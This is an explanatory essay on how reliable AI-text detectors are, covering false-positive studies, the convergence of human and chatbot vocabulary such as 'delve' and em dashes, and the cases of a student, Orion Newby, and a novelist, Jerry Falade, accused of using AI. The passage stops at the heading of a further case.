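GPTZero missed 100% of machine texts when limited to flagging 0.5% of human texts, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. It flagged the same 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. A school that insisted on a 0.5% limit would therefore have to reject a detector that works well at 1%. On most kinds of text, the free detector ranked human and machine writing little better than at random, so no threshold could make it work well on them.

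Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same texts they used to count the errors. A school that set a threshold this way on its own old essays should expect its false-positive rate on new essays to be somewhat above its cap.

### Published authors and applicants to a master's programme

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were among the 165 fiction passages.

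That is a false-positive rate of nearly 10% on fiction, compared with about 0.25% when Jabarian and Imas tested the same company's detector on excerpts from novels. Those novels were published before 2000, while Epoch AI used short fiction from websites, and the detector may have changed between the two tests. Whatever the reason for the difference, a detector's accuracy on novels is weak evidence of its accuracy on short stories.

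As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* independent human texts could still have an underlying false-positive rate as high as about 3/*n*, which is 0.6% for 495 passages. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the passages are not fully independent and the limit should be somewhat higher.

Private writing is a stricter test of detectors, because the companies that make them are unlikely to have trained on it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so applicants in the first three years had almost no chance to use it.

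In those three years, GPTZero gave its "AI" label with high confidence to virtually none of the essays. The researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, including 39% of domestic applicants and 69% of international ones. (GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.)

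The years 2020 to 2022 serve as a baseline. The programme and the detector stayed the same, and the questions hardly changed, so false positives at the low rate of those years can't explain a rise to 56%. But some applicants may now write more like chatbots without using one, which could explain part of the rise.

### Two detectors on the same web pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the web. They drew 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the web, and used 30 snapshots from before 2022 as their baseline. Pangram gave them free credits, but they report that it did not direct the research.

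Two free detectors, each set to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection, flagged more than that on old English web pages. Pangram's small public model flagged 4.5%, and Binoculars, which relies on perplexity, flagged 3.0%. The Pangram model flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it was reacting more to page templates than to the prose. A threshold that produces 1% false positives on clean test data can therefore produce several times as many in use.

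Visokay and colleagues also checked how often the two detectors made the same mistake. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million old pages that were at least partly in English. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would be 5,422, which is the number of pages multiplied by both false-positive rates. The figures are so close that a mistake by one detector is almost no help in predicting whether the other will make it too.

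The detectors of 2023, by contrast, often wrongly flagged the same TOEFL essays, probably because most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. Binoculars and Pangram's free model work differently. On the old pages, flagging only the texts that both flagged would reduce the false-positive rate to 0.3%, from about 3% for Binoculars and 10% for Pangram's free model. This rule would also miss more machine text. On one standard collection, each detector caught about 72% of the machine texts, but only 58% were caught by both.

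Pangram's paid product, Pangram 4, wrongly flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, even though Visokay and colleagues counted its "mixed" verdicts as flags. The free model wrongly flagged 1,593 of the same pages, about 800 times as many, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. A critic who tests the free model and a customer who pays for Pangram 4 may both say they used Pangram, despite the large difference in error rates.

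### Language models as detectors

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent test of general language models as detectors. Many people mocked the magazine *Granta* for asking the chatbot Claude whether a machine had written a prizewinning story, but Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine was only a few months too early. They gave each model one document at a time and asked what share of its ideas and of its wording came from AI, with quotations as evidence. A document counted as machine-written if the model put the share of AI wording at half or more.

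On 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one as machine-written and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged 0.10%, or about ten documents. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, flagged 2.15%. On a slightly larger set that included other languages, the cheap model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite flagged about 18%. A teacher who asks an AI whether a person wrote a text could therefore get a very reliable answer or a very unreliable one, depending on the model.

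The models might have done well because they had already seen these public texts, or because old texts mention old dates. Claude Opus 5.5 did cite a date in 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human documents. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the three strongest models they tested this way changed at most four verdicts on wording, no more than when given the same prompt again.

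Desai and colleagues also left out 2,002 human documents, including everything not in English, because they suspected that some contained machine translation or other machine text. With those documents included, Pangram 4.1's false-positive rate was about 0.1%. One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram, another co-wrote the technical report on Pangram 4, and the company gave credits to the project. These ties are a reason to want independent tests, but Epoch AI also found Pangram's false positives to be very rare, as did Jabarian and Imas.

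The last column below gives the highest false-positive rate for Pangram that would fit each result, assuming independent texts.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Upper limit for Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0% | 0% | – | 1% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 0.01% | – | – | 0.03% |
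| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0% | – | – | 0.03% |

At least four versions of Pangram produced these results, so the table covers a product line rather than a single program. One of the collections that Desai and colleagues used contains 657 essays by people learning English. A detector with a bias similar to that of the 2023 detectors would have flagged hundreds of them.

### Short texts, other languages and unreliable tools

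Short texts give a detector less evidence. On texts of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the genre, though they had only 160 such texts by people. Originality.ai gave no score for some of them, which may be the most sensible response. Binoculars did better on longer text, flagging 6.9% of the shortest old web pages and 1.3% of the longest, but Pangram's free model made most of its mistakes on long pages.

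In languages other than English, the best detectors miss machine text more often than they flag human text. The old pages that Visokay and colleagues tested included 4,724 that were not in English, and Pangram 4 flagged at most two of them. But it caught only 71% of the machine texts in a collection covering several non-English languages. Ozaman's tests on Kazakh showed that weaker detectors can make both kinds of error much more often.

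The greatest risk to an honest writer may be an accuser who uses a bad detector. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports the results when the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through five detectors. Pangram reported 0% AI for all ten. Originality.ai reported at most 1%, and Grammarly at most 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker's from 71% to 100%. Ten articles are too few to measure small error rates, but they are enough to show that Sidekicker was useless on this kind of writing.

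### When a person wrote it and a model polished it

AI-assisted text causes far more trouble for detectors than purely human text. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) asked whether a conference could enforce a common rule that lets peer reviewers use a language model to improve the grammar and flow of a review but not to supply its content.

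The study started with 3,499 reviews written between 2013 and 2017. Language models then polished these reviews without seeing the papers, under instructions to keep the meaning and technical content. The researchers discarded polished versions more than 25% longer than the original. Pangram labelled none of the untouched reviews "AI" or "mixed", and GPTZero labelled 1% of them "AI". After polishing, Pangram labelled 3.1% "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%.

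Saha and colleagues point out that a false-positive rate of 3% would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations among the 75,000 reviews of one large conference, assuming a model had polished every review. If only a third of reviewers had used a model this way, there would be about 750, still far too many when the charge is misconduct. Edits like Grammarly's suggestions did not cause the same problem. Reviewers were flagged significantly more often if they also gave the model the paper or forgot to tell it to keep the content, because the model then tended to add its own points.

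Karr and colleagues found much higher rates for research abstracts. They had a Gemini model revise a separate set of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and Pangram flagged 80% of the revised versions and GPTZero 49%. They told the model to make at least some changes, which invites more rewriting than asking it to preserve the content. They also counted any score of at least 0.5 as flagged, while Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI". The risk that AI-polished text is flagged can therefore be 3% or 80%, depending largely on what the writer asked the model to do.

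Whether these flags are false depends on the journal's rule. Pangram flagged 80% of the polished abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study. If the journal bans all use of language models, those flags are correct, and 80% is Pangram's sensitivity. If it allows this kind of polishing, the flags are errors against authors who followed the rule, and 80% is the false-positive rate. Better software can't settle which reading is right, because the detector analyzes only the wording and the rule is about how the author worked.

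Pangram flagged 15% of the recent abstracts that nobody had revised for the study, and GPTZero flagged 9%. These are not known to be mistakes, because the abstracts' authors may have used AI. Pangram's rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors behave unevenly across subjects, but theologians may simply use AI more for this kind of writing, since neither detector flagged old abstracts in any subject.

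Many detectors have a middle label, usually "mixed", and researchers disagree about how to count it. Visokay and colleagues treat it as a flag. Desai and colleagues count a document as machine-written only if the estimated share of AI text is at least 50%. The admissions study leaves "mixed" out of its main results, but its researchers found broadly similar results when they counted it. The label is a milder false accusation against someone who wrote every word alone, but it may be exactly right for someone who had a model polish a draft.

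Judging ideas separately from wording might suit a rule that allows AI polishing. On texts with human ideas and AI wording, the best three of Desai and colleagues' models correctly classified the ideas as human in 97% to 98% of cases. They would still wrongly flag 2% to 3% of the writers who had followed the rule, about the same share as in the test on peer reviews. The lightest edits in one collection of these texts changed a median of only 2% of the words.

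### Verdicts that change with the surrounding text

Tests on whole documents don't show how a detector will classify a passage cut from one. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that a reader accused him of using AI for about 300 words of an essay he had published a year earlier. Pangram classified the passage as 100% AI with high confidence. When deBoer submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram classified it as 100% human, also with high confidence. He then split the passage into smaller pieces, and Pangram classified those as human too.

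DeBoer says he has never used AI to write or edit anything he publishes. Even if readers doubt him, at least one verdict must be wrong, because an essay can't be wholly human if one of its passages is wholly machine-made. The contradiction alone doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Saha and colleagues note that Pangram assesses long texts in sections, so a passage may get a different verdict when it shares a section with other sentences.

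In another trial, deBoer added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words he wrote in 2017. Pangram rated the result 100% AI, although the true share was 23%. He points out that many people misread Pangram's percentage as the probability that AI wrote the text.

Pangram's defenders reply that 300 words are too few for a reliable verdict and that the result for the whole essay should count for more. DeBoer answers that Pangram accepts texts as short as 50 words, so it should either work on them or display its uncertainty prominently. He also wrote a 100-word paragraph himself, in about fifteen minutes, that Pangram classified as AI. Defenders dismiss such exercises as artificial, but he replies that some people write that way naturally. That is plausible, especially for students who have learned to write by formula. But one deliberate paragraph can't show how many such people there are, and the tests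 on thousands of old documents suggest that there are few.

DeBoer's stronger point is that an accuser can keep testing passages until a detector makes a mistake. He has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT's release, and he estimates that they contain some 18,000 paragraphs. A detector that wrongly flagged one paragraph in 10,000 would flag about two of his. An accuser could present one of those as if it were the only passage they had tested, and the detector's low error rate would make the accusation look convincing.

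### What a flag is worth

The table gives the positive predictive value, worked out with Bayes' theorem, for a detector that catches 95% of machine texts.

| False-positive rate | 1% of texts machine-made | 10% machine-made | 50% machine-made | Wrongly flagged, per million human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100 |
| 1% | 49.0% | 91.3% | 99.0% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 8.8% | 51.4% | 90.5% | 100,000 |

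The best detectors of 2026 come close to the rate in the first row on old English text. Pangram's free model was in the last row on the old web pages. If each text has a different author, the last column is also the number of people wrongly flagged. Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, a service that checked 100 million human essays a year would wrongly flag 10,000. People can often disguise machine text, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a flag.

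The web and the admissions essays give some idea of real base rates. Visokay and colleagues estimate, after correcting for the detectors' errors, that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. They put the figure at 33% for English-only pages and about 6% for American government and university sites. Flags from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be right about 98% of the time on the English-only pages, about 85% of the time on the government and university pages, and almost never on pages from 2019.

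The 56% from the admissions study is a share of applicants, not essays. In 2023 and 2024, applicants with any flagged essays had 2.3 of them on average. If that was still true in 2025, about a quarter of all the essays were machine-written, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, around 97% of flags on single essays would be right. But an honest applicant submits five essays, so at that rate nearly 5% of honest applicants would have at least one flagged if the mistakes were independent. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, one in 2,000 would.

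All of these calculations use error rates from old text, and the rates for new text may be higher. Desai and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Carbon 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram classified as human. It flagged 0.5% of them, about 50 times its rate on the older documents. Some of those articles may have been machine-written, perhaps by a newer model that Pangram doesn't detect, and their dates can't rule that out as they could for the older documents.

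## The word "delve" and the em dash: how human and machine style grow alike

A detector's error rate on old text is a good guide to its error rate on new text only if people still write as they used to. Two familiar signs of machine writing, the verb "delve" and the em dash (a long dash that can replace a comma, a colon or brackets), suggest that people's habits are changing. Models learned both from human writing, and people are now picking up some of the models' habits.

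### Why models "delve"

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then pay people to compare its answers, and train it further to make the kind those people prefer more likely. Either stage could lead the model to favour particular words.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that chatbots had probably made more common. They compared abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and picked out 50 words whose use had spiked for no obvious reason. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write new versions of 10,000 older abstracts and found that it overused 21 of the 50. "Delves" had risen most, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

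The 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's versions, so the model probably didn't get the habit simply by copying its training text. Tuning is a likelier cause. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue the same abstracts, one from before preference tuning and one from after it. The tuned version used the verb "underscore" about 29 times as often. (It had also learned to follow instructions, so preference tuning wasn't the only difference.)

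Juzek and Ward then tested whether human raters prefer text with the words the tuned model uses unusually often. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of machine-written abstracts in which one abstract contained more of these words. Participants preferred that abstract in 52.4% of ratings. Juzek and Ward argue that even a slight preference could shape a model when training repeats it on a large scale.

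This result is fragile. The researchers discarded about half the ratings, mostly because participants failed attention checks. When they allowed for differences between raters and between abstracts, the estimate stayed at 52.4%, but its standard error was about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is possible. They also left out abstracts containing "delve", because some people had grown wary of the word. In their 2024 experiment, Indian participants had tended to prefer abstracts that did not open with it.

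### The theory about African raters

In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, collected angry replies, including one that called the word "normal regular parlance in Nigeria". Willison's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* summarises a theory from the Guardian journalist Alex Hern that links ChatGPT's use of the word to Nigerian English. AI companies often hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and many people speak excellent English, and those raters may have rewarded words from their own formal English.

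Juzek and Ward checked this against a collection of English texts from different countries and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words. In PubMed, "delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in 2020, so a sample of that size might contain it once or not at all. Their later experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it had no raters from richer countries for comparison.

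In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi compared how closely word pairs from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 matched Nigerian and American English, because a major rating company had closed its Nigerian operation between the two releases. Chooi takes the results as evidence that raters' style passes into models. But the two models differed in much besides their raters, and comparing them can't show why ChatGPT used "delve" so often. The theory is plausible but unproven, since hurried raters anywhere might treat certain words as a sign of quality.

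Marcus Olang', a Kenyan writer whose work readers had taken for a chatbot's, has a broader explanation. In a 2025 essay he accepts that his prose resembles ChatGPT's, with its balanced sentences and transitional phrases, but says ChatGPT writes like him and millions of others who learned formal English at school. He could be right no matter who rated the models' answers, since the models also trained on a great deal of formal prose. Readers who treat that style as a sign of machine writing will suspect the people who had to learn it.

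### Em dashes in different models

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted the em dashes in essays that twelve models wrote on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, the newer GPT-5.4 used 1.4, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. A rule that flagged GPT-4.1 for its dashes would therefore also have flagged at least one of the human essays, and would have missed GPT-5.4 and the two Llama models.

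Freeburg traces models' use of em dashes to Markdown, a simple code for formatting text on the web, which marks breaks with rows of hyphens and list items with single hyphens. In this theory, models learn from Markdown to separate ideas with dashes, and tuning then strengthens or removes the tendency. One small Llama model used a few em dashes before tuning and none afterwards. But Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test, because it can explain a model that uses many dashes as easily as one that uses none. Another theory is that the habit comes from the 19th-century books in the training data.

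The cause of models' well-known habit of writing "not X but Y" is just as uncertain. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the habit to advertising copy on the web and to preference tuning, but describes this explanation as an inference.

### From models into papers and speech

Researchers can measure influence in the other direction, from chatbots to published writing, because chatbots spread so suddenly. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. Using 14 million PubMed abstracts, they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the forecast with actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The pandemic had also made many words more common, but most of those described its subject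 matter, such as "respiratory", while nearly all the excess words of 2024 concerned style. The share of abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer style words exceeded the forecast by 11 percentage points, so Kobak and colleagues concluded that at least 10% of the year's abstracts had been processed with a language model.

A follow-up found far more. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied the full text of 1.2 million papers and improved the calculation. Let q be the share of papers that contain a word and h the share expected without language models. Even if every paper that a model had edited contained the word, the share of edited papers would have to be at least

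(q − h) / (1 − h).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a forecast of 33%. The formula gives 17/67, so models had worked on at least 25% of abstracts. With larger groups of words, the estimate rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The 89% includes any paper with signs of a model's help, even if the model polished only one section.

The estimate assumes that authors' own vocabulary would have followed its old trend. If researchers have picked up words from chatbots and now use them unaided, the method counts their papers as edited. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small. Their figures fit a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing. The team also found that papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used to contain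 far fewer of the marker words than papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared.

Published papers can't show whether authors have adopted a word themselves, because a chatbot may have put it there. Speech is better evidence. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found words such as "significant" becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, but speakers often prepare those talks in writing, so a chatbot may have supplied those words too.

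In its latest version, from 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyses 737,083 hours of podcast conversation that a classifier had judged unscripted. To forecast how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than forecast (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The excess was about 31% in business podcasts, and there was none in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, though only 13 of those rises were statistically clear.

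An experiment with 496 people suggests how this happens. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two names for a thing, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People can therefore pick up a chatbot's words without realising it, though the experiment tested only everyday synonyms after a short delay and doesn't show how long the effect lasts. They may later use those words in an essay they write without a machine, and a reader who looks for such words will suspect the essay.

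### Dropping the suspicious words

Once a word becomes notorious, some people avoid it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" became much less common in abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people drew attention to it in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but fewer people notice, kept becoming more common. Authors may have been deleting "delve" from chatbots' drafts, so the decline doesn't show that they changed their own style.

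"Delve" fell in podcasts too, eventually to 15% below the forecast in science and technology and 35% below it in a general sample. Speakers can't use a chatbot to edit a word out of spontaneous conversation, so some were probably avoiding it. But newer models also use "delve" less, so people may have come across it less often. Other words that ChatGPT uses often, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their forecasts.

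The em dash is at least as notorious, but its use has not declined in the same way. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, looked for em dashes in the discussion sections of papers on medRxiv, a site where medical researchers post work before peer review. The share of papers with at least one was 4.0% in 2022, 4.4% in 2023, 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 it was 20.9%, so the rise may have stopped. The share hardly changed for acknowledgments, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that em dashes have also become more common in American politicians' press releases.

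These totals could hide many writers who have stopped using em dashes, if others have started using them or let a chatbot add them. Jenny Campbell dropped the dash and added mistakes after the accusations on Reddit, but stories like hers can't show how many honest writers do the same.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether a warning about AI detection changes how people write. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help, and about half saw a notice that an AI detector would analyse the result. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which was "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons.

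That effect is small. Tabach calculates that chance would rarely produce it, but the calculation treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent when they involved only 41 texts. One or two convincing writers in the warned group could account for the whole difference. The texts offer no other explanation, since the two groups did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured, and most writers in both had pasted in a chatbot's reply almost unchanged. The writers also faced no penalty if the detector caught them. A student who writes without AI and fears a false accusation has much more reason to change style, and this experiment included nobody in that position.

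### How overlap limits every judge

If human and machine writing grow alike, no judge can avoid making more mistakes. Schnell explains this limit with a quantity called total variation, or TV. Every possible text has some probability that a person would produce it and some probability that a machine would. To calculate TV, we take the difference between the two probabilities for each text, ignoring minus signs, then add up the differences and halve the total. TV is 0 if people and machines write the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

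The best any judge can do with a text is to name the likelier source, and the judge will be wrong whenever the text came from the other one. If human and machine texts are equally common, this gives

best average error = ½(1 − TV).

Suppose a judge can see only whether a text contains an em dash. TV is then the difference between the share of machine texts with a dash and the share of human texts with one. In the imaginary example below, people start using em dashes more often while developers train models to use them less.

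| | Human texts with an em dash | Machine texts with an em dash | TV | Best average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 60% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Later | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 45% |

The judge's clue was useful at first but ended up little better than a coin toss. Czuma's figures are close to those in the second row. In 2025, 32.1% of medRxiv papers whose authors declared AI help had an em dash in the discussion, compared with 19.9% of the rest. With equal numbers from each group, a judge who looked only at the dash would be wrong at least 44% of the time. Some authors in the second group must have used AI without declaring it, so the dash may be a somewhat better clue to actual use. Czuma stresses that it still can't show who or what wrote any particular paper.

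### Why detection need not fail

Schnell cites work by Sadasivan and colleagues, who used the same limit to analyse detectors and found that paraphrasing machine text made it much harder to detect. The formula gives the error for a particular amount of overlap. It does not show that detection must fail as models improve, because it does not predict that the overlap will keep growing.

People and machines can also use the same words without producing the same texts. Suppose a judge can check 100 separate clues, each as weak as the em dash in the second row of the table, which appears in 25% of human texts and 35% of machine texts. If the clues are independent, counting them can cut the judge's average error from 45% with one clue to about 14% with 100 and below 2% with 400. Chakraborty and colleagues, whom Schnell also cites, study how much extra text a judge needs when only a small difference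 remains.

Clues to machine writing are not fully independent, and the way they cluster can be informative. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found almost no correlation between papers' use of "underscore" and "delve" in 2022 (0.018), but a correlation of 0.311 by 2024, as one would expect if some papers had been written or edited with a chatbot that tends to use both words. A paper that contains several such words is therefore much more suspicious than a paper that contains one.

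Results from actual detectors put a minimum on how much human and machine writing still differ, because a detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate can't exceed TV. On the collections Desai and colleagues used, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the wholly machine-written texts and wrongly flagged almost none of the English human ones. For texts like those, TV must be at least about 0.97, despite the vocabulary that people and models share.

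Language models have also become much better judges. On one sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) got 55% of its verdicts on wording right, GPT-5.2 (2025) got 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) got 94%. Earlier models were therefore far from the limit of accuracy, so detection can improve for a while even if the overlap between human and machine writing grows. The improvement doesn't show whether the two are growing apart, because every model judged the same documents.

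Several studies from 2026 report that machine prose is becoming more uniform, which may make it easier to recognise. Different companies' models still have distinct styles. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Many people also remain recognisable, which would be impossible if everyone now wrote like a chatbot. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, though it did far worse with people whose writing it had seen little of.

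Convergence could still extend beyond vocabulary. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tracked the abstracts of 638,937 preprints from 2015 to 2026. The use of "delve" rose and then fell, but words kept getting longer and phrases kept getting less deeply nested. The abstracts mix unaided and AI-assisted writing, so nobody can tell how much people's unaided writing has changed. If people do adopt the models' sentence structure as well as their words, it will become harder to judge whether a person or a machine wrote even a whole text.

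So far, single markers have become unreliable faster than evidence from a whole text. A developer can remove "delve" from a new model while people who learned the word from an old one keep using it. A model that wrote informally fooled the expert reader who took slang as a sign of human writing, but it did not fool the majority of the five experts, who together looked at many features.

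## A student, a novelist and a prize winner who had to answer accusations

When a writer denies using AI, even strong evidence from a whole text doesn't settle whether they did. Someone then has to decide whom to believe and how much the writer must prove. In 2026 a New York judge, a team of literary agents and the organisers of an international prize each made such decisions, using very different standards.

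### Orion Newby's essay

On 28 January 2026 a New York court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, a student it had found responsible for using AI. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Randy Sue Marber (2026) writes that Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi in August 2024 and joined a programme that gives autistic students extra support. That November he submitted an essay for a world civilization course after getting help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin's detector gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met Newby, and then filed a report accusing him of using the generative AI in Grammarly, a program best known for correcting grammar.

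The two described their meeting differently. Newby said he denied using Grammarly to write the essay. Oelze reported that Newby said he had used Grammarly but denied that AI had fabricated the essay. Both accounts could be accurate, since a student can use the program to correct grammar without having it write anything.

Newby objected in writing to Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer. Newby's parents had run the essay through ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own detector, and both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. On 3 December Lacombe sent Newby a notice that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the right to register for courses. The penalty was mild, but his parents learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and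 wins*.

The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, their system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The office's notice cited the professor's accusation as the finding. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who replied two days later that a group of faculty had reviewed Oelze's evidence and reasoning and thought them good enough.

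A New York court reviewing a private university's disciplinary decision can consider only whether the university had a rational basis for it and substantially followed its own rules. Marber found that Adelphi had failed on both counts. Oelze's email undermined the accusation. The rules entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, but he had no chance to consult one. They also required a finding to rest on the weight of the relevant information, but Lacombe had not considered the parents' two detector results. Lacombe had also ruled on the appeal after issuing the original decision.

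Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's detector was accurate or who wrote the essay. Newby had argued that the detector was "not sufficiently accurate" and that his disabilities and tutoring had influenced his style, while Adelphi called the program "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in court papers, as Newsday reported. But CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI. The law firm Steptoe refers to a misconduct hearing in its guidance to universities on the case, though the ruling describes only a meeting and an exchange of letters.

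A university that gave its students an adviser and a separate appeal might therefore rely on the same score and win in court. The ruling also doesn't make the parents' results good evidence. ZeroGPT is one of the programs that gave erratic scores to the Authors Guild's ten human-written articles. Adelphi had to consider ZeroGPT's result, but it could have given it little weight.

### Jerry Falade's novel

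In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Texas, lost a book deal reportedly worth more than $2 million. Minotaur Books had won an auction against 13 other publishers for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, but his own agents then withdrew the novel. They told publishers in an email that they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). They had accepted Falade's assurance that he had not used AI to write or edit it, but could no longer substantiate that assurance.

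The email concerns what Falade's agents were willing to vouch for and does not accuse him of having a machine write the book. One of the agents, Marc Gerald, said an editor raised concerns partway through submissions and that Falade then gave conflicting answers about his use of AI, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million after allegations* (2026). Falade denies writing the book with AI and says he used it only for research. He also says nobody asked him about AI, which contradicts the agents' account. He told a trade magazine he was concerned that someone had put the book through faulty detection software, and Gerald denied it.

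The agents have not explained how they reached their conclusion, so outsiders can't weigh the evidence. Conflicting answers can be a sign of dishonesty, but they can also come from an unclear question. A writer who looked something up with a chatbot might truthfully say both that he used AI and that he did not use it to write. Nothing public shows whether that happened here.

Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents gave up a commission of probably at least $300,000. That suggests they took the decision seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the manuscript. Agents depend on publishers' trust, and might lose more by selling a book they had come to doubt, even if the doubt was mistaken. A publisher that pays $2 million for a novel also needs to own it, and under the US Copyright Office's 2025 guidance, machine-generated material qualifies for copyright only if a person has contributed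 enough of the expression. Writing prompts is not enough.

Falade had no procedure for appealing his agents' decision like the one Adelphi's rules promised Newby. He has hired a lawyer and says he will keep trying to publish the book. Nobody is entitled to a book deal, so agents may reasonably act on less evidence than a university needs to find misconduct. But Falade lost far more than a student who has to attend a workshop, because of a doubt about his records that his agents have never publicly explained.

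### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

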